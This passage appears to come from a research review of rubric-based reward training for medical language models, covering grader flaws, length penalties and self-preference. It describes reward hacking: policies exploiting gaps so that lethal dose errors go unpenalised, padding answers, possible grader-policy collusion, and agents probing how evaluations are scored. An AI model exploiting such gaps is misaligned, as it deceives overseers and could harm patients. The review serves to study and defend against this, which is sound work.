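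Adjusting scores for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. With the adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3 and GPT-5.6-sol scores 41.2. Undoing it gives about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6-sol, so the medical model leads only when length is not penalized. At the same rate, the additive run's 11,700-character answers would lose 76 points, and the untrained model's answers would lose 8.

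The formula applies the same length penalty per character to a vital warning as to padding. That is tolerable in a benchmark average but could be dangerous in a training reward. In the edit test, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the additive reward by 0.9 points. At HealthBench Hard's penalty rate, removing 115 characters raises the score by the same amount. If both figures applied, a model could increase its reward by deleting its most important recommendation whenever that recommendation was longer than about 115 characters.

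### Updating the rubric during training

A developer can also add criteria as new faults appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had the model o3-mini compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version of the policy or the original model. o3-mini turned the differences into about eight extra criteria per question, which the grader used alongside the original rubric. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. Two answers earn full marks under the fixed rubric for saying that limewater turns milky, but comparing them can reveal that one adds an unnecessary remark about solubility.

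According to the theoretical argument, the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria lowers the maximum possible error, but the argument doesn't cover cases where the model invents bad criteria.

AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness in which a model compares answers, provides both an ordinary win rate and one corrected for length.

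| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus new criteria from comparisons with an earlier version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

With fixed rubrics, the whole gain disappears once the test corrects for length. The updated rubrics keep a gain of 2 to 3 points over the untrained model. Some of the new criteria target padding, such as one that requires an answer to avoid "over-enumeration". The method also did better than adding a fixed set of general criteria to every question. But Rezaei and colleagues tested it on general and scientific questions, not medical ones, and the win rates came from model judges. The method looks promising for advice, but the gains after length correction are small.

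### Dropping criteria at random

The benefits of *Rubric Dropout*, which slows the late decline caused by false credit, varied with policy size. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's late score on HealthBench Hard from 23.2% to 26.2%. It did nothing for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, but dropping about 30% raised that policy's score by 1.7 points. The 8-billion-parameter policy improved most in context awareness, where the share of criteria met rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. That is encouraging because a model can't adapt to the user's situation just by adding standard phrases.

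Randomly dropping criteria does much less to reduce compensation. In the chest-pain example, if each criterion has a 50% chance of counting at each step, the answer without the ambulance still wins 50% of the time, the safer answer wins 45%, and the rest are ties. The dangerous answer's average lead falls only from 2 points to 1. Dropping criteria also can't add a penalty that the rubric never contained. *Rubric Dropout* measured its gains with a stronger grader on another rubric, so they don't show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

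### Scoring prerequisites

Some points deserve credit only if a more basic one is right. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model mark such links between criteria before training. During training, their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is doubtful. With one prerequisite, the rule is:

adjusted credit = grader's score × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

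Here q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. The value of λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion makes no sense without the prerequisite.

In the bicarbonate rubric, explaining why the first correction is only partial earns 4 points. Suppose those points depend strongly on recommending about 150 mEq. An answer that gives the explanation but recommends 400 mEq would then earn 0.8 points for it instead of 4. If the grader assigned a 50% chance that the dose was right, the explanation would earn 2.4. A strict rule would give the explanation 0 whenever the grader rejected the dose, even by mistake.

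On 500 HealthBench conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GEAR scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for additive scoring and 54.6 for the strict rule. Grading with GPT-4.1 and HealthBench's official method showed a similar gain. Placing the prerequisite links at random gave 55.8, so the gain depends on identifying real prerequisites. A simpler fix, writing the prerequisite into each criterion, raised the average over medical, writing and legal tests from 66.5 to 70.2, over half of the improvement from GEAR, which averaged 73.3.

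The strict rule's poor result seems to conflict with ProRubric, where all-or-nothing groups did better than additive scoring. The difference may come from the graders. Lv and colleagues applied the strict rule to separate verdicts from a small grader, so one mistake could cancel the credit for several sound points. In cases labelled by people, the rule kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. ProRubric's grader reads a whole group and gives one verdict. The experiments also used different models and rubrics, so we can't tell from them which approach is better.

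In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from additive scoring in 72.9% of the pairs with a clear winner. They judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether the medical content was correct. Lv and colleagues also didn't run the test that additive scoring failed, which compares the trained policy with the untrained one without using a rubric. GEAR can withhold credit for a detail that rests on a wrong dose, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

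## Which dangerous errors leave the score unchanged?

A dangerous error leaves the score unchanged when no criterion checks the detail that is wrong. Suppose that answer A to the bicarbonate question, which scored 1.00, also recommended intravenous potassium at 1,000 mEq an hour instead of 10. That rate would kill the patient, but the answer would still score 1.00 because the rubric doesn't mention potassium. If the hundredfold error were in the bicarbonate dose instead, the answer would lose the 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq and score 0.77.

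In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar example, in which an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as one with a safe instruction. They then measure how often errors change a rubric score.

### Why specific facts help

Their first experiment used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a plausible false one. They kept 490 of 1,000 pairs and dropped the rest because the correct answer made sense only alongside the study it came from. Graders scored both answers in each pair separately against the same rubric. The measure of success is the paired AUROC:

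paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A value of 1 means the correct answer always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance level. These are the results for the 195 hardest pairs.

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B as grader | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 general criteria for every question | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 |
| About 8 broad principles written for each question | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
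| About 29 criteria naming specific facts | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

When the criteria are general, the result depends on the grader's medical knowledge. The smallest grader scored the false answer above the correct one more often than the reverse. Criteria that stated specific facts helped all three graders and narrowed the gap between them, because each grader could compare the answer with those facts instead of relying on its own knowledge. Tailoring a rubric to the question is not enough, since GPT-4.1 did worse with the tailored principles than with the 12 general criteria, which at least included checking for factual errors.

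To test this explanation, Farrow and colleagues removed every criterion that checks a specific fact, which made up 79% of the criteria in the most detailed rubrics. GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662 because both answers received the same score more often (39% of pairs, up from 3.6%). The false answer won less often, in 14.4% of pairs compared with 19.0% before.

Even 0.792 probably overstates the rubrics' performance, because the model that wrote the detailed criteria had access to the rest of the research abstract from which the correct answer came. A small language model that only compared each answer with that text did almost as well as the rubrics.

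### Planting one error in an answer

Error injection isolates a single mistake, whereas MedHallu's false answers differ from the correct ones in many ways. Farrow and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then used two other models to select which of 13 types of error each answer could plausibly contain. If both selected the same type, another model inserted an error of that type without access to the rubric.

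A program then checked that the edit was small. A dose error, for example, could replace no more than six tokens. Another model checked that the answer still read naturally and that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Edits that failed got one more attempt.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change diagnosis or management. One edit recommended aspirin for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers recognised this as dangerous.

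The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. In one pair, the edit attributed a correct statistic about hair transplants to an invented study. A doctor thought this might persuade the patient to have the operation, while a physiotherapist thought it would not change the patient's care.

### Errors that lower the score and errors that don't

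The table shows the results for HealthBench, including how often the score fell or stayed the same. In the remaining cases, it rose. The last column gives the share of cases in which none of the physicians' case-specific criteria concerned the altered content, as judged by a majority of three models.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Score fell | Score unchanged | No relevant criterion |
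|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advises waiting when care is urgent) | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Over-triage (urges emergency care needlessly) | 72% | 46.6% | 41.8% | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 41% |
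| Overgeneralisation from limited evidence | 67% | 20.3% | 69.7% | 64% |
| Wrong dose or timing | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Additional, unsupported diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 66.8% | 80% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 72.6% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold (such as a blood pressure target) | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% |
| Failure to ask for missing information (6 pairs) | 56% | 0% | 67% | 33% |

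Dose and threshold errors are the most worrying. They could change the patient's care, according to every review, but the score fell in at most a fifth of cases.

Across all types, the score fell in 31.1% of HealthBench pairs, stayed the same in 57.7% and rose in 11.2%. It fell even less often on the other benchmarks, in 16.1% of pairs on LiveMedBench, which uses clinical cases from the internet, and in 7.0% on HealthBench Professional, where it stayed the same in 89.2%.

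HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 on HealthBench, so its rubrics are less likely to include a criterion about the altered detail. But adding criteria does not solve the problem by itself, since ten more criteria about bicarbonate would not catch the potassium error. Within HealthBench, longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but their AUROC was no better because the extra criteria also broke ties in favour of the answer with the error.

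A stronger grader helps somewhat. On one set of HealthBench pairs, the score fell for 39.8% of pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30.8% with GPT-4.1. More than half of the pairs still tied with either grader.

### Criteria written before the answer

Physicians write a rubric before they know what the answer will contain. They can predict that a question about chest pain calls for urgent advice, so they often include a criterion that an answer would fail if it understated the urgency. But they can't predict every drug, dose, threshold or study an answer might mention, which adds to the shortage of criteria for what an answer should avoid.

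A relevant criterion may still miss the error. Farrow and colleagues counted a criterion as relevant to a dose error if it referred to the drug, but an answer can name the right drug and give the wrong dose. When they used only relevant criteria, the AUROC for dose errors was just 0.616. General criteria, such as those shared across HealthBench, did no better than chance on these errors (0.511).

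Longer answers may make the problem worse. Planted errors lowered the score less often in longer answers, although the correlation was weak (−0.16). Training on rubrics often makes answers longer, which could add statements that no criterion checks.

### Several demands in one criterion

Some omissions leave the score unchanged because a single criterion covers several items. Suppose a 6-point criterion requires "at least one of the following" three warning signs. An answer that lists one sign gets all 6 points, even if it leaves out the other two. If the criterion requires "all of the following", an answer that leaves out one sign loses all 6 points, and leaving out the other two doesn't lower the score further.

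Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for such flaws in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria as bundling several demands and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, meaning they test the wrong thing or are needlessly narrow. These figures depend heavily on which model does the flagging. When a flag required a majority of five models, the shares fell to 11.3% and 55.9%, and the models often flagged different criteria. A majority also judged that 89.1% of conversations lacked a criterion for something the user's request implied. No clinicians checked these judgements.

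Dixit and Hosseini then split the bundles into separate criteria, divided the points equally among them and regraded the same answers. On the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, while splitting "all of" bundles raised them by 18.9 points. If the grader had just become stricter or more lenient, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction.

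Splitting bundled criteria into separate ones did not change the ranking of six models. That is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, which depends on how answers to the same question rank against each other. In 52 of 219 bundles that asked for at least one of several things, the answer met exactly one demand, so it got full credit where separate criteria would have given only partial credit.

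Splitting an "at least one" bundle into separate items does not always improve a rubric, because sometimes one item is enough, as when any of three drugs would be suitable. Splitting can also weaken a penalty. More than half of these bundles on MentalHealthBench list faults, and an answer with just one of the faults loses all the bundle's points. When the bundles were split, such an answer lost only a share of the points, and most models' scores rose slightly.

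### Targeted criteria and fact checks

One possible remedy is to add criteria for known types of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 types into penalty criteria and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. Using the matching criterion, GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6% of the answers with fabricated evidence and 86.4% of those with over-triage. But it flagged only 30.8% of those with dose errors, because the criterion named the type of error without giving the correct dose. It flagged 16.7% of the answers with threshold errors and 2.2% of those with omissions.

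GPT-4.1 flagged about 45% of the original answers for failing to ask for missing information. Each of the other criteria flagged less than 2%.

The result for fabricated evidence is also weaker than it looks. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still called the evidence fabricated in 29 of them. It did the same in 8 of 10 answers with real studies from before 2024. The criterion may respond more to the presence of citations than to whether they are false. Using it as a training penalty could teach a policy to stop citing research.

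A fact check can catch errors that nobody predicted. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, search Google for each one and judge whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs where the planted error had left the rubric score unchanged. GPT-4.1 identified the error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of all the errors. It caught 83% of the dose errors.

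However, GPT-4.1 also flagged the corresponding claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody had verified o3's answers. But a reward based on this check could penalise many sound statements along with the false ones.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to look for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

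In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The revised rubric also covers the location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers to general questions, where one answer was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

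In tests with three small policies trained on 2,000 general queries, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. The gains over the best earlier method were often small. For the smallest policy, the length-controlled win rate was 15.6% before training, 22.8% with the earlier method and 24.3% with RubricArmor.

None of these tests was specifically medical. RubricArmor would repair a rubric that misses the potassium error only if the attacking model produced that error and the second model identified the rate as lethal. RubricArmor can fix many gaps in a rubric, but a new answer can always contain a false statement that the attacking model did not generate.

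*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on tasks that have no honest solution, using answers designed to earn credit anyway. On 45 selected tasks, these answers succeeded at least 36% of the time, whichever model wrote the rubrics. But the remaining gaps are hard to measure, since for one model the rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending only on how the researchers verified success.

### The effect on training

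If a sound answer and one with a dangerous error get the same score, GRPO gives them the same advantage. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to the bicarbonate question earn full marks, and 2% of those contain the lethal potassium error. If training reinforces all full-mark answers equally and raises their share to 60%, the developer would see only a rising score while the error goes from 0.2% of all answers to 1.2%.

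The error-injection results suggest that training is least likely to discourage dose errors. On HealthBench, under-triage lowered the score in 72.8% of pairs and raised it in 3.7%, so training should usually discourage it. Fabricated evidence lowered the score in 18.8% of pairs and raised it in 15.6%. On HealthBench Professional, dose errors lowered the score in 3.6% of pairs and raised it in another 3.6%, so training would not consistently discourage or encourage them.

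This is an inference from how the reward works, because Farrow and colleagues did not train a model. In practice, a policy that learns to get some doses right might become more accurate about others. It might also make more mistakes as it adds detail to earn points. This happened in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, but they did not track dangerous errors by type.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical model by rewarding correct final answers rather than rubric scores. The model's combined quality score rose from 3.42 to 3.65, but its rating for factual support fell by 0.43. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness almost unchanged.

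Dou and colleagues added a fact-checking penalty to the rubric-based training of Baichuan-M3. The share of claims that medical sources contradicted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the model's rubric score on HealthBench slipped from 66.2 to 65.1. The percentages come from a stricter version of the system that supplied the penalty, so they may overstate the improvement.

A simple penalty on the share of false claims would create new shortcuts. A policy could add trivial true statements to dilute the false ones, or say less to avoid the risk of being wrong. Dou and colleagues therefore group similar claims and give more weight to those central to the answer. They also apply the penalty gradually:

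reward = task score + λ × fact penalty

The fact penalty is zero or negative, and the multiplier λ scales it. λ is close to 0 when the task score is below 0.75, reaches 0.5 at 0.85 and is close to 1 above 0.95. This lets the policy learn to give useful answers first, but it also means a false claim in a mediocre answer barely lowers the reward.

To save time, the system reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it can treat claims that differ slightly in dose as equivalent, and they rely on how claims are grouped and weighted to limit the resulting errors.

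## Can the grader and the model it trains come to collude?

People use "collusion" for three different things when they discuss AI graders, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- Shared tastes and blind spots: the grader likes a kind of answer, or misses a kind of mistake, that the policy already tends to produce. This can be true before any training.
- Adaptation: training makes the policy write more of whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Neither model has to intend this, and the grader need not change at all.
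- Deliberate coordination: the grader recognises the policy's answers and knowingly scores them too high.

Many graders favor answers from models that resemble them, although how much varies widely and some graders rate such answers lower. The training experiments described earlier clearly show models adapting to their graders, but none of the studies discussed here shows the two deliberately coordinating.

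### Separating self-preference from leniency

A grader that gives its own answers high marks may be generous to everyone, or its answers may be good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, allow for both possibilities by looking only at criteria that an answer fails:

self-preference ratio = (false credit rate for the grader's own answers) ÷ (average false credit rate for answers from unrelated models)

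The false credit rate is the share of failed criteria that the grader marks as met. The ratio is the grader's false credit rate on its own answers divided by its rate on other models' answers. A grader that wrongly accepts 20% of failures in both groups has a ratio of 1. If it accepts 20% of its own failures and 10% of other models', the ratio is 2.

Twelve models graded their own and one another's work, first on tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. In LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass. GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, or 38%. The average for unrelated models was 1.9%, which gives GPT-5 a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and the largest Qwen model showed no clear bias. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1.

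GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve graders on the coding tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A grader can therefore be highly accurate overall and still have a serious weakness in judging one model.

A strong model may make subtler mistakes that any grader would find harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three other capable models on tests that GPT-5 and the other model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to accept its own failing code. The comparison isn't perfect, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, but subtlety alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A simpler explanation is that when a model misunderstands a problem while writing code, it often misunderstands it again while grading.

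### Mixed results on HealthBench

HealthBench has no program to determine the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority vote of five large graders from different families. They then checked how much the results depended on that choice. The table shows the ratio as first measured, the ratio when the grader's own family had no vote, and the ratio when only models of similar quality were compared.

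| Grader | First measure | Own family has no vote | Similar models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On every measure, GPT-5 and the small Gemma model favour their own answers, while Llama 4 Maverick is harder on its own. Several of the other graders favour their own answers in some comparisons and are harder on them in others. GPT-oss-120B seems perfectly fair at first only because it helped determine which verdicts counted as correct. Across all twelve graders, self-preference and self-criticism roughly cancel out.

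Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on whole scores, after subtracting each grader's average generosity. Gemma 3 4B raised its own HealthBench score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Leniency may account for part of the larger figure, because a lenient grader adds more points to weaker models. A grader that accepts half of all unmet criteria adds 30 points to a model that truly scores 40 but only 15 to one that scores 70. Subtracting average generosity doesn't remove this difference, and Gemma 3 4B, a very lenient grader, marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. But leniency can't explain all of Gemma 3 4B's gain, because the two Llama models had lower true scores and gained less than 2 points under the same grader.

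Self-preference was strongest for criteria about communication, emergency referrals, global health and complex responses. When a grader judged its own answer, its odds of giving undeserved credit rose about 2.2 times as much for emergency referrals as for criteria without a theme label. The estimate for communication was 6.5, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 38. Criteria that penalise a fault were only slightly more affected than others (1.08). The result for emergency referrals is the most worrying, because a patient could be harmed if a grader gives credit for a weak warning.

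### Ranking the same answer

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used ranks instead of verdicts. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked on the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question on five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them. The answers were unlabelled and in random order.

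rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

The bias is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. It averaged +1.22 places and was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 (Qwen3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). General leniency can't cause this, because moving one answer up a ranking moves another down. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.5 to 0.6 places. Including the additional checks described below, the study covers 13,760 judgments.

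The judges' biases differ partly because some had more room to raise their own rank. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5 at about 2.0 on average, so it could gain only about one place by ranking itself first. Its bias of 0.97 is therefore nearly the maximum possible, although it looks small next to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Showing the judges who had written each answer barely changed their bias, which fell from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the 200 questions used for this check. Judges seem to respond to an answer's style or content even when the author isn't named.

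Removing the five scoring criteria didn't help either, and the bias was 1.26 on 100 questions. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. This goes too far, because they did not test criteria that name the facts of a case. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, such criteria made graders rely less on their own medical knowledge. Specific criteria may still help, although the coding results show that they don't guarantee fairness.

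The study also can't show that the judges were wrong. Its physician review is incomplete, so the judges' scores can only be compared with those of other models. A model's own judge might sometimes be right to score an answer higher than the other seven do.

### Why other studies disagree

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a medical grader called PrecepTron, found no systematic self-preference. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answered cases from four clinical tasks and scored one another's answers, and the researchers compared the average scores.

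The choice of scores over ranks may explain much of the difference, because Ansari and colleagues' data look far less one-sided when measured by scores. Four of their eight judges gave their own answers higher scores than outside judges did, two gave almost the same scores, and two gave lower ones. The average difference was only 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher, probably because it scores all answers strictly.

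A small difference in scores is also hard to detect in a small sample. One of Buckley and colleagues' tasks had only six cases, and the largest had 143. Their rubrics also fit the tasks closely. On one task, an answer gets full marks if its list of possible diagnoses includes the correct one, so the grader's taste matters less. The null result is therefore some evidence against large biases on those tasks, but it doesn't rule out small ones or biases on open-ended advice.

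*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) reports mixed results on whether graders favour their own or related models' answers, using its benchmark, MedQADE. Four of five models marked their own answers correct more often than graders from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often than outside graders did. Graders also favoured related models in five of six comparisons, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was harder on Gemini 2.5 Flash than outside graders were.

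This measure doesn't separate self-preference from leniency. A grader that accepts too many answers from every model will seem to favour its own, and one that is stricter than the others will seem biased against them. Philipp and colleagues had physicians' verdicts on the same answers, but they measured bias by comparing each grader with other graders. Comparing each grader with the physicians instead, and subtracting its leniency towards other models, would give a clearer answer.

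### What self-preference does in GRPO

A bias that distorts a ranking of different models may have no effect in training, because GRPO cancels any bonus that all of the policy's answers share. False credit spread evenly over all unmet criteria also cancels on average, because it shrinks both the standard deviation of the scores and the gaps between them by the same proportion.

Self-preference matters when it raises the scores of some of the policy's answers more than others. In the bicarbonate example, if the grader preferred answer B's style strongly enough, training would make the overdose more likely, just as it would if the grader wrongly accepted the dose.

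Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't train any models. Their ratios can't predict this effect because they compare answers from different models and don't measure differences among one model's answers. Self-preference is a more direct problem when a developer compares several models or chooses the best answers from different models as training examples.

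### Same-family and cross-family training

Training with a grader from another model family does not prevent reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a Qwen model with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the grader, and the model's advice became much less appropriate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen model with OpenAI graders, and the weaker grader gave increasing false credit throughout training.

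Training can produce real improvement even when the grader and the model it trains come from the same family. In ResidencyRL, one Gemini model graded another, and blinded physicians preferred the trained version.

It remains uncertain how much risk a related grader adds in training, because these three projects used different tasks, rewards and models, and none of them changed only the grader's family. A direct test would train the same policy twice on the same rubrics, once with a grader from its own model family and once with an equally accurate grader from another family. Clinicians would then compare the two trained models.

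### A related judge can hide the damage

There is better evidence about which judge to use for testing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three judges to measure appropriateness, the score on physicians' consensus criteria. One judge, Doubao-lite, is from the same model family as the training grader.

| Model | Doubao-lite (related to training grader) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
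| Untrained | 78.0 | 54.1 | 33.7 |
| Trained with additive scoring | 69.8 | 26.0 | 14.4 |
| Trained with four levels of credit per group | 78.7 | 36.3 | 20.1 |

One outside judge scores more harshly than the other, but by both judges' scores, additive scoring reduced the model's appropriateness by more than half. By Doubao-lite's scores, the loss was about a tenth. A developer who relied on Doubao-lite would also conclude that four-level credit had fully reversed the loss, but both outside judges still score the model trained with four-level credit far below the untrained one.

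Part of this comes from ordinary leniency. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores are correct, Doubao-lite gave the untrained model credit for about 52% of what it had missed. The same leniency would raise the additive model's score from 26.0 to about 64.5, which is 13.5 points below the untrained model instead of 28.1. But Doubao-lite gave it 69.8, so it was even more lenient with the trained model. For the model with four-level credit, the same calculation predicts 69.5, over 9 points below the actual score. These gaps would be expected if the trained models had adapted to errors that both Doubao graders make, although the calculation ignores the criteria's weights.

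A preference for longer responses may be one of those shared. In one run, halving the response length limit lowered the coverage score by 2.8 points when Doubao-lite was the grader, but by only 0.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was.

A similar conflict can arise if one model both writes the rubrics and judges the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's grouped criteria and scored the models trained on them. When Doubao-lite wrote the grouped criteria instead, the appropriateness score DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fell only from 39.8 to 38.1. The overlap doesn't seem to have affected the result much, though this was a single run.

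### Grading by an earlier copy

A model can also learn from a grader that is a copy of itself. Pombal and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop in which the model improves by its own standards without getting better at the task.

Suppose a model answers a question with the same wrong dose 60% of the time and the correct dose 40% of the time. A copy of the model grades whether each dose is "appropriate", and accepts each dose as often as it would recommend it. The wrong dose then earns credit 60% of the time and the correct one 40%, so training makes the wrong dose more common. Self-grading in this example strengthens whichever answer is already more common, so it would have made the model more accurate if the model had been right 60% of the time.

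The outcome also depends on whether the grader is updated during training. A frozen copy keeps its original 60-to-40 preference for the wrong dose. If the developer replaces it with a newer copy of the policy once the policy gives the wrong dose 80% of the time, the preference becomes 80 to 20. The correct dose then earns credit less often, so the mistake becomes harder to unlearn. A criterion that names the correct dose can break this loop because the grader can check the answer against it.

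Training the grader and the policy together could make the grader more accurate or lead it to collude with the policy, depending mainly on whether the grader's training includes evidence from outside the two models. If clinicians regularly check the policy's latest answers and the grader learns from their verdicts, it can correct its mistakes as the policy starts to exploit them. If the grader's own reward rises with the policy's score, the easiest way to increase that reward is to mark every criterion as met. All answers would then get the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from GRPO.

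### Evidence for deliberate coordination

An undeserved high score reflects deliberate coordination only if the grader recognises the answer as the policy's, knows that it fails a criterion, and marks the criterion as met anyway.

Some graders may be able to recognise their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine graders whether they had written each answer. When a grader identified a piece of code as its own, it was 1.88 times as likely to give false credit as it was for unrelated models' code. When it failed to recognise its own code, the ratio was 0.72. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. Recognition might cause the favouritism, but the two could also occur together because an answer typical of a model is both easier for it to recognise and closer to the kind of answer it scores highly.

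Ansari and colleagues' labelling test provides some evidence against deliberate favouritism. Putting a name on every answer should have made it easier for a judge to favour its own model on purpose, but the bias became slightly smaller. The test isn't conclusive, because a judge could in principle hide its favouritism when the labels are visible.

Deliberate conduct by the model being trained is less hypothetical. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents had tried to find out how an evaluation was scored. But an agent can do this without the grader's help. In ordinary rubric training, the grader is frozen and receives no reward, so it cannot learn to cooperate with the model.

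### Other families, panels and hidden names

Using a grader from another family is a sensible precaution, especially when the rubric leaves medical facts to the grader's judgement. The policy's own misconceptions are then less likely to earn credit, but the policy can still adapt to the new grader's mistakes. Switching to another model from the same family may not help much, since GPT-5's false credit rate on HealthBench was 1.37 times as high for related models as for unrelated ones.

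A model's name also doesn't show whose text it was trained on. Earlier research cited by Pombal and colleagues found that graders can favour models trained on text the graders wrote. Many small policies begin by imitating a larger model, as RubricHub's policy did with answers from GPT-5.1. A developer therefore needs to know who made the model and where its training data came from.

Panels reduce self-preference further. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five graders from different families on the coding tests, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell to 4.2, from 20 when GPT-5 graded alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On simple instructions, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

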